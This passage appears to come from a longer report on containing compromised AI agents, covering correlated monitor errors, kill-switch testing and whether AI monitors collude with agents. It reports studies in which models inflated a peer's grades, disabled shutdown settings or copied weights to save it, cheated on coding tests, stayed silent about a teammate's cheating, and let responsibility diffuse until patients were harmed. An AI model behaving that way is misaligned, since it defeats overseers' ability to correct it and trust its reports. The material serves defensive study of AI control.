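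Supporters of the method objected to the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that voting can be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless, and they had warned that their result might not apply to other programs.

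*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, whereas about 115 would have been expected if they had failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, even when different companies' models had written them.

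Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting a few poor programs, including one that failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, about as often as many of the faulty programs did alone. This suggests that consulting additional monitors protects well against one bad monitor, but much less against a mistake that good monitors share.

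### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models learn from much of the same text, and companies copy one another's training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

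Models from the same company shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This complicates pairing the two best models available.

The same pattern appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Forecasting errors are not the same as missed alerts, but the figure gives some idea of how much two monitors' misses could overlap. If each monitor missed 5% of compromised agents and their misses were correlated that strongly, about 3.9% of compromised agents would get past both, so the second monitor would catch only about a fifth of those the first missed.

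Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

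Results for code are more encouraging, though failures are still far from independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%.

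Choosing models that behave differently also helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models answered open-ended prompts, then tested them on ten unrelated sets of questions. After allowing for chance, the most different pairs shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

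None of these studies gives a value of β for monitors that watch agents. They mostly use exam questions and programming problems, where a shared error often means choosing the same tempting answer. A monitor that misses a compromise can give only one wrong answer, "healthy", so the percentages don't carry over directly. Still, the studies make a β of zero very hard to believe, and 20% may well be optimistic for two monitors built on similar models.

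A company can estimate β better by running both of its monitors on the same 1,000 staged incidents. If each monitor misses 50 incidents and about 12 of those are missed by both, β is roughly 20%. If both miss the same 30, the second monitor adds little. Real attacks may be less familiar than staged ones, so the true β could be higher.

### A stop that works when the monitors don't

A company that uses two monitors should usually build them on models from different families, and preferably not on the model that runs the agent. But choosing models by family is a poor substitute for measuring what the two monitors miss together. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that a monitor's skill mattered more than its model family, so a weak monitor from another company may only add noise.

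*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors that read the same source can fail together even if they run on different models, and that adding a plain rule engine helped. At the freight company, one monitor could read the invoice agent's activity while another compares refunds with the company's own payment records. A fixed rule could separately flag any export of more than a few dozen customers' records.

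The switch should be simple and on a machine where the agent has no account and can't change any settings. It also helps if the switch works before anyone has diagnosed the attack. Matsuoka notes that revoking credentials, isolating machines and blocking outside connections can stop an attack that nobody fully understands yet. This partly protects against the weaknesses in the *SecRespond* results, because a containing system that can't reconstruct an attack may still be able to interrupt it.

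A company's monitors usually depend on the same switch, so none of them can stop an agent if the switch fails. Suppose software updates break it unnoticed about once a year. If the company tests it monthly, each fault lasts about two weeks on average, so the switch is out of order about 4% of the time. Two independent monitors might miss only 0.25% of compromised agents, but more than 4% would still keep running. Weekly tests would cut the switch's downtime to about 1% and would probably cost much less than a third monitor.

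A useful test covers the whole process from the alert to the stop, which is the part that failed at OpenAI in September 2026. Staff could start a harmless agent, plant an alert about it, and time how long the agent can still act. They should also check that its credentials no longer work and that nothing restarts it. Some drills should take place at night without warning, since the staff on duty then will have to make the decision.

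The company can limit the damage from a takeover of the containing system by giving it permission to stop agents and almost nothing else. An attacker who controls the system can still halt healthy agents or suppress alerts, but if the system can't release agents, grant permissions or edit the logs, the attacker can't use it to move money or hide the evidence. The enforcement software should accept only a short list of orders, such as "stop this agent", so that text from a poisoned invoice can't pass through the containing system and become a different kind of command.

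People need a way to stop agents that doesn't go through the containing system. The freight company's night dispatcher could have a separate account that can revoke the invoice agent's keys, a printed list of those keys, and phone numbers for the bank and the email provider. The account should not depend on the company's usual login service, which the same incident may have taken down. The dispatcher also needs clear authority to use it without waking a manager.

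If the agents fail closed, the dispatcher also needs a way to restart them, because a broken containing system could otherwise keep the lorries in the yard until morning. A manual override could let the booking agent run with a person watching it in place of the monitor and its riskier permissions turned off. The override should expire after an hour unless the dispatcher renews it, so that protection resumes even if everyone forgets to turn it back on.

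## Could the containing system side with the agent?

Suppose the freight company's monitor reads the log of the customer exports at 2.41 a.m. and raises no alert. The next morning, someone points out that the monitor and the invoice agent run on the same model, and asks whether the monitor covered for the agent.

A monitor that failed to act on a compromised agent's exports may have colluded with the agent, meaning that it recognised the compromise and chose to protect the agent. But two other explanations could leave the same log. The monitor may have mistaken the exports for the monthly backup, the kind of error that language models often share. Or the company's two monitors may both have noticed the exports, and each left them for the other to handle.

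The company can try to tell these explanations apart by replaying the log many times with one detail changed. A monitor with a blind spot will miss the exports whichever program the log names. If it was relying on another monitor to catch them, it should do better when told that no other monitor is running. If it flags the exports when the log names an unrelated program but not when the log names a copy of itself, favouritism is the more likely explanation.

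To collude, a monitor needs a reason to help the agent, some way to recognise or reach it, and a low chance of being found out. Economists have studied the same problem in human supervisors since the 1980s.

### The inspector who can be bought

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a factory with an owner, an engineer and a worker. Economists call them the principal, the supervisor and the agent, where "agent" means whoever does the work. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner can't spot the faults in time to adjust the worker's pay, so the engineer checks a sample and reports how many are faulty.

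If the owner pays the engineer a fixed wage, the engineer gains nothing by lying unless the worker can secretly reward the engineer. If the worker can, both are better off when the engineer reports fewer faults and they share the pay the worker would have lost. In this extreme example, the owner learns nothing from the reports and might as well not hire an engineer.

The secret reward usually isn't money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers, so managers struggled to find out what was happening in the workshops.

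To keep the supervisor honest, the principal has to make a truthful report worth at least as much as the agent can offer for silence:

r ≥ kS

Here r is the reward for reporting, S is the agent's loss from exposure, and k is the share of a bribe's value that reaches the supervisor. Suppose S is 100 and half of any bribe's value is lost in transfer, perhaps because a favour is worth less to the supervisor than to the agent. The agent will offer at most 100, of which the supervisor receives at most 50, so the reward must be at least 50.

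Spot checks reduce the reward needed to keep the supervisor honest. Suppose they uncover a fifth of all cover-ups, and the supervisor loses 100 each time. The agent will now offer at most 80, because the supervisor's silence no longer guarantees the agent's safety, and 40 of that reaches the supervisor. Subtracting the supervisor's average loss of 20 leaves it a gain of 20 from a cover-up, so a reward of 20 for honesty is enough.

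*Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) argues that the share lost in transfer depends on how much is at stake and how much risk each party will bear. What the colluders hide from each other also matters. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) worked out which contracts survive when the parties can make side deals but each knows things the other doesn't. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) found that a supervisor is still worth having in that situation, even if nobody can verify the supervisor's reports. But *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) found that the best collusion-proof arrangement gives up some efficiency in a related model where the parties' private information is correlated.

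Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) point out that large rewards for reporting also tempt supervisors to extort people who have done nothing wrong by threatening to report them. In their model, the best design may tolerate some bribery but never extortion, because extortion penalises good behaviour. A monitor trained with a reward for every stop might similarly learn to stop uncompromised agents.

### What stands in for the bribe?

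An AI monitor has no wage and no use for money. The nearest thing to r is the habit of honest reporting it keeps from training, when developers strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. Once the monitor is at work, its training is usually over and nobody rewards it for a particular verdict. The nearest thing to a bribe is anything else it has been trained to favour, such as finishing a shared task or sparing a colleague. Nobody can yet measure the two in the same units, so the freight company can use the inequality to see what to compare, but not to calculate a number.

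A shared reward in training could give the monitor a stake in the agent's success, and so a reason to side with it, before either has offered the other anything. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play every role in a team, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists, and rewarded the whole team for its joint result. The training did not reward reporting to outsiders. At ten points during training, the researchers tested the model in three simulated scenarios, with 30 runs of each.

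The agents almost always refused to do harm themselves. In one scenario none took control from the humans, in another none joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a doctored safety report refused. But they became less willing to report harm as training went on. At training step 50, an agent reported the planned cyberattack to the human evaluation team in 77% of runs. This fell to 20% by step 100 and was zero from step 186. Until step 180, at least one agent considered raising the alarm in nearly every run, so for most of training, failure to notice the attack doesn't explain the drop in reporting.

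Reports about the attempted takeover fell just as sharply. In the scenario with the doctored safety report, however, the share of agents that told the regulator fell from 68% to under 40%, then recovered to 53% by the end. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the declines may have occurred because outside reporting wasn't rewarded, but they didn't train a comparison model to test this. They also cite 2025 work by Agrawal and colleagues, which found that single agents blow the whistle less often when their tasks are more complex or when they have other options.

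The split between refusing and reporting matters for containment because a monitor that refuses to take part in an attack can still be useless if it doesn't report it. Until someone isolates the cause, it seems prudent not to train a monitor on the success of the agents it will watch.

### Drexler's case for diverse systems

Eric Drexler argued in 2022, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and know that the others are in the same position. It is harder if there are many systems with different histories and opposed tasks, if they can communicate only through narrow channels, and if each makes a single decision without knowing the wider situation. It is hardest when a single system can ruin the scheme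 by defecting.

Drexler adds that engineers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. Several independent critics catch more bad answers than one, and a model that starts fresh on each question gives more consistent results.

As with missed alerts, extra monitors help only if they decide independently whether to collude, so three copies that always make the same choice offer no more protection than one.

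Critics reply that very capable systems could all do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, and would be clever enough to see it. They might not even need to communicate if each could predict what the others would do. On this view, a designer who expects them to betray one another is hoping that they won't think of cooperating. Drexler answers that such systems would also realize that some of the others are unlike them, which makes collusion risky. He also argues that he needs only one arrangement that works, so the critics must show that collusion would defeat every possible arrangement.

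Drexler's argument seems stronger for today's models, provided that the company builds the diverse arrangement. Many containing systems would fail his conditions because one monitor watches the same agent every night, and both may run on the same model. His argument is also about systems that answer questions, not agents that act in the world for hours. A monitor can be quite close to a question-answering system if the only question it has to answer is whether a set of exports matches any invoice.

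### Copies need no bargain

When the monitor and the agent are copies of the same model, the monitor may side with the agent without being offered anything in return. If training has given the model some aim of its own, both copies have it, and the monitor may let the agent continue because it would have done the same thing in its place.

In Tirole's terms, a supervisor that shares the agent's goal is a worse problem than one that takes bribes. If escape is worth 100 to the agent and half of any bribe is lost in transfer, a bribed supervisor receives only 50. A supervisor that cares about the escape as much as the agent does values it at the full 100, so the reward for honesty has to be at least 100. Secrets make human colluders bargain badly, but they may matter less between copies of a model, since each copy can guess fairly well what the other wants.

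The weak point in the argument that a copy would side with the agent is the assumption that copies share aims. They would share an aim about the world, such as finishing a particular piece of research. But if each copy mainly aims to do well at its own task, a monitor told to catch intruders and an agent told to settle invoices have different aims, and the monitor does well by catching the agent. The roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board in July 2026 cooperated, and according to Zarov and colleagues none alerted a human, but those agents were all working on similar tasks and none had been assigned to report the others.

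### Grading a colleague that may be shut down

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested more directly whether one model will protect another. The researchers gave a model a routine job at a fictional company, such as grading another AI agent's work or tidying a server that held the other agent's weights. The scenario informed the model that the other agent faced shutdown, for example if its grade was too low, and described how well the two had worked together in the past. For the grading job, the researchers chose work that deserved a failing grade. Nobody asked the model to protect the other agent.

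All eight models in the study sided with the other agent at least some of the time. They inflated its grades, switched off the shutdown setting or copied its weights to safety. They protected even agents they recognised as uncooperative. They protected helpful agents more, and did so in 99% of runs for the most extreme combination of model and task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) concludes that AI managers may not grade other agents accurately if a bad review could get them shut down.

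*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each condition. It confirmed that models favour agents they have worked well with, but not the size of the effect. Its figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter's team then reran Gemini with their own unchanged set-up and also got results that differed from their original ones, perhaps because Google had altered the model.

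The replication's most useful addition was to replace the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI. So the behaviour looks more like a general reluctance to get a colleague removed, which models may well have learned from people, than solidarity among AIs. That makes a conspiracy between AI systems less of a worry, but it doesn't help the freight company much, because a lenient monitor lets the exports continue whatever its motive.

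These tests also make protection more likely than it would be in most containing systems, because they tell the model about its relationship with a colleague and then let it determine what happens to that colleague. The freight company doesn't need to tell its monitor about any relationship with the agent or about what will happen to the agent.

Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, openly refused the job on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. An open refusal is at least visible as a failure, unlike a false grade.

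### Who reports a cheating teammate?

While Potter and colleagues asked models for a verdict, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, studied what agents report without being asked. They ran 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model and a fourth member that followed a script. Every agent had a coding task that it couldn't complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. In a third of the teams, the scripted member announced in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did.

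Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned this to the user in about 87–97% of their final reports, while the other five models did so in 0–20%. One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message, so its silence is not evidence about its loyalty. Telling agents that a human auditor read the chat made little difference. With the warning, 31% reported the cheating, compared with 29% without it.

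The two Claude models never cheated, while the other five usually did. An agent that has just cheated has an obvious reason not to mention a teammate's cheating, though the study didn't test that explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro agents also cheated more often after the scripted member admitted cheating (98%) than when it said nothing (78%), and some described cheating as the team's norm. Only 45% cheated when the scripted member said it had reported the broken test honestly.

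The agents didn't know which model their teammate ran on, so the experiment can't show whether a model favours copies of itself. Agents would probably also report more often if that were their whole job. Still, the models differed so much that a company should test the particular model it plans to use as a monitor. It also has a reason to keep that monitor out of the agents' chat, where it could adopt their excuses.

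### When each leaves it to the others

Silence can also come from the way a company divides the work. People are less likely to act in an emergency when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) found something similar in teams of Claude agents that had no wish to help anyone cheat.

In the main test, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. An agent working alone tended to favour the patients, while a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model more often favoured the budget. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis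 cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

The researchers then checked whether anyone in each team had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, and adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to about 4 points. Diffusion of responsibility seems to account for 84% of the gap here. It explained much less on a second task, a news recommender, where the link was consistent for only one model.

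Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer to take personal responsibility. Teams did better when the manager put one programmer in charge of safety, with the power to change any file, and best when the manager also wrote down what a safe system had to do.

A containing system has a named job and the power to do it, so it may be less likely than a member of an ordinary team to leave action to others. The risk returns when a company adds a second monitor and tells each about the other. It would be safer to have each monitor answer as if it were alone and let simple software combine the answers.

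### Remedies and their costs

Buying the monitor from a different developer is the obvious defence against it sharing the agent's aims. But this requires sending the agent's logs, including customer records, to a second company, whose model may be worse at monitoring. Changing developers also won't fix a general reluctance to get colleagues removed, since the models in the replication protected humans too.

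A weaker monitor is less able to plan a cover-up, but it will also miss more compromises. A small language model is not necessarily more impartial, either. In the replication's tests of the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to protect their peers more, though not at every step up in size. A narrower task is probably a better safeguard than a smaller model, because a program that can output only the probability that an export is theft has few ways to help the agent.

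The company can also remove the monitor's reason for leniency by not telling it which model took the actions it is judging, how helpful the agent has been or what will happen to the agent. Tirole noted that long relationships help people collude, which may be why organisations bring in outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Starting a fresh monitor session for each check does the same at almost no cost. The new session has no record of what is normal for the agent, but ordinary software can supply figures such as the usual number of refunds a night.

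Giving each monitor separate evidence helps against shared mistakes and also makes a cover-up harder to sustain, because a false "healthy" report from one monitor will conflict with what another has read. Khalil and colleagues similarly conclude that fighting corruption should start with making information "hard", meaning difficult to fake. The drawback is that each monitor sees only part of the evidence, so they will sometimes disagree about healthy agents, and somebody has to settle the disagreement.

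The most dependable remedy is a stop that, once triggered, takes effect without any AI system's approval. The fixed rule on exports of more than a few dozen customer records could hold them as well as flag them. The monitor could order further stops but couldn't cancel this one. A monitor that sides with the agent could then do no more damage than one that does nothing. The drawback is that the rule would also hold the genuine monthly backup until a person releases it, even if the monitor is certain that nothing is wrong.

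A patient thief could still take 30 records a night without triggering the rule, and in that case the company does depend on the monitor's honesty. Random checks of the logs from nights when the monitor reported nothing would make it riskier for the monitor to hide a theft, as they do in the factory.
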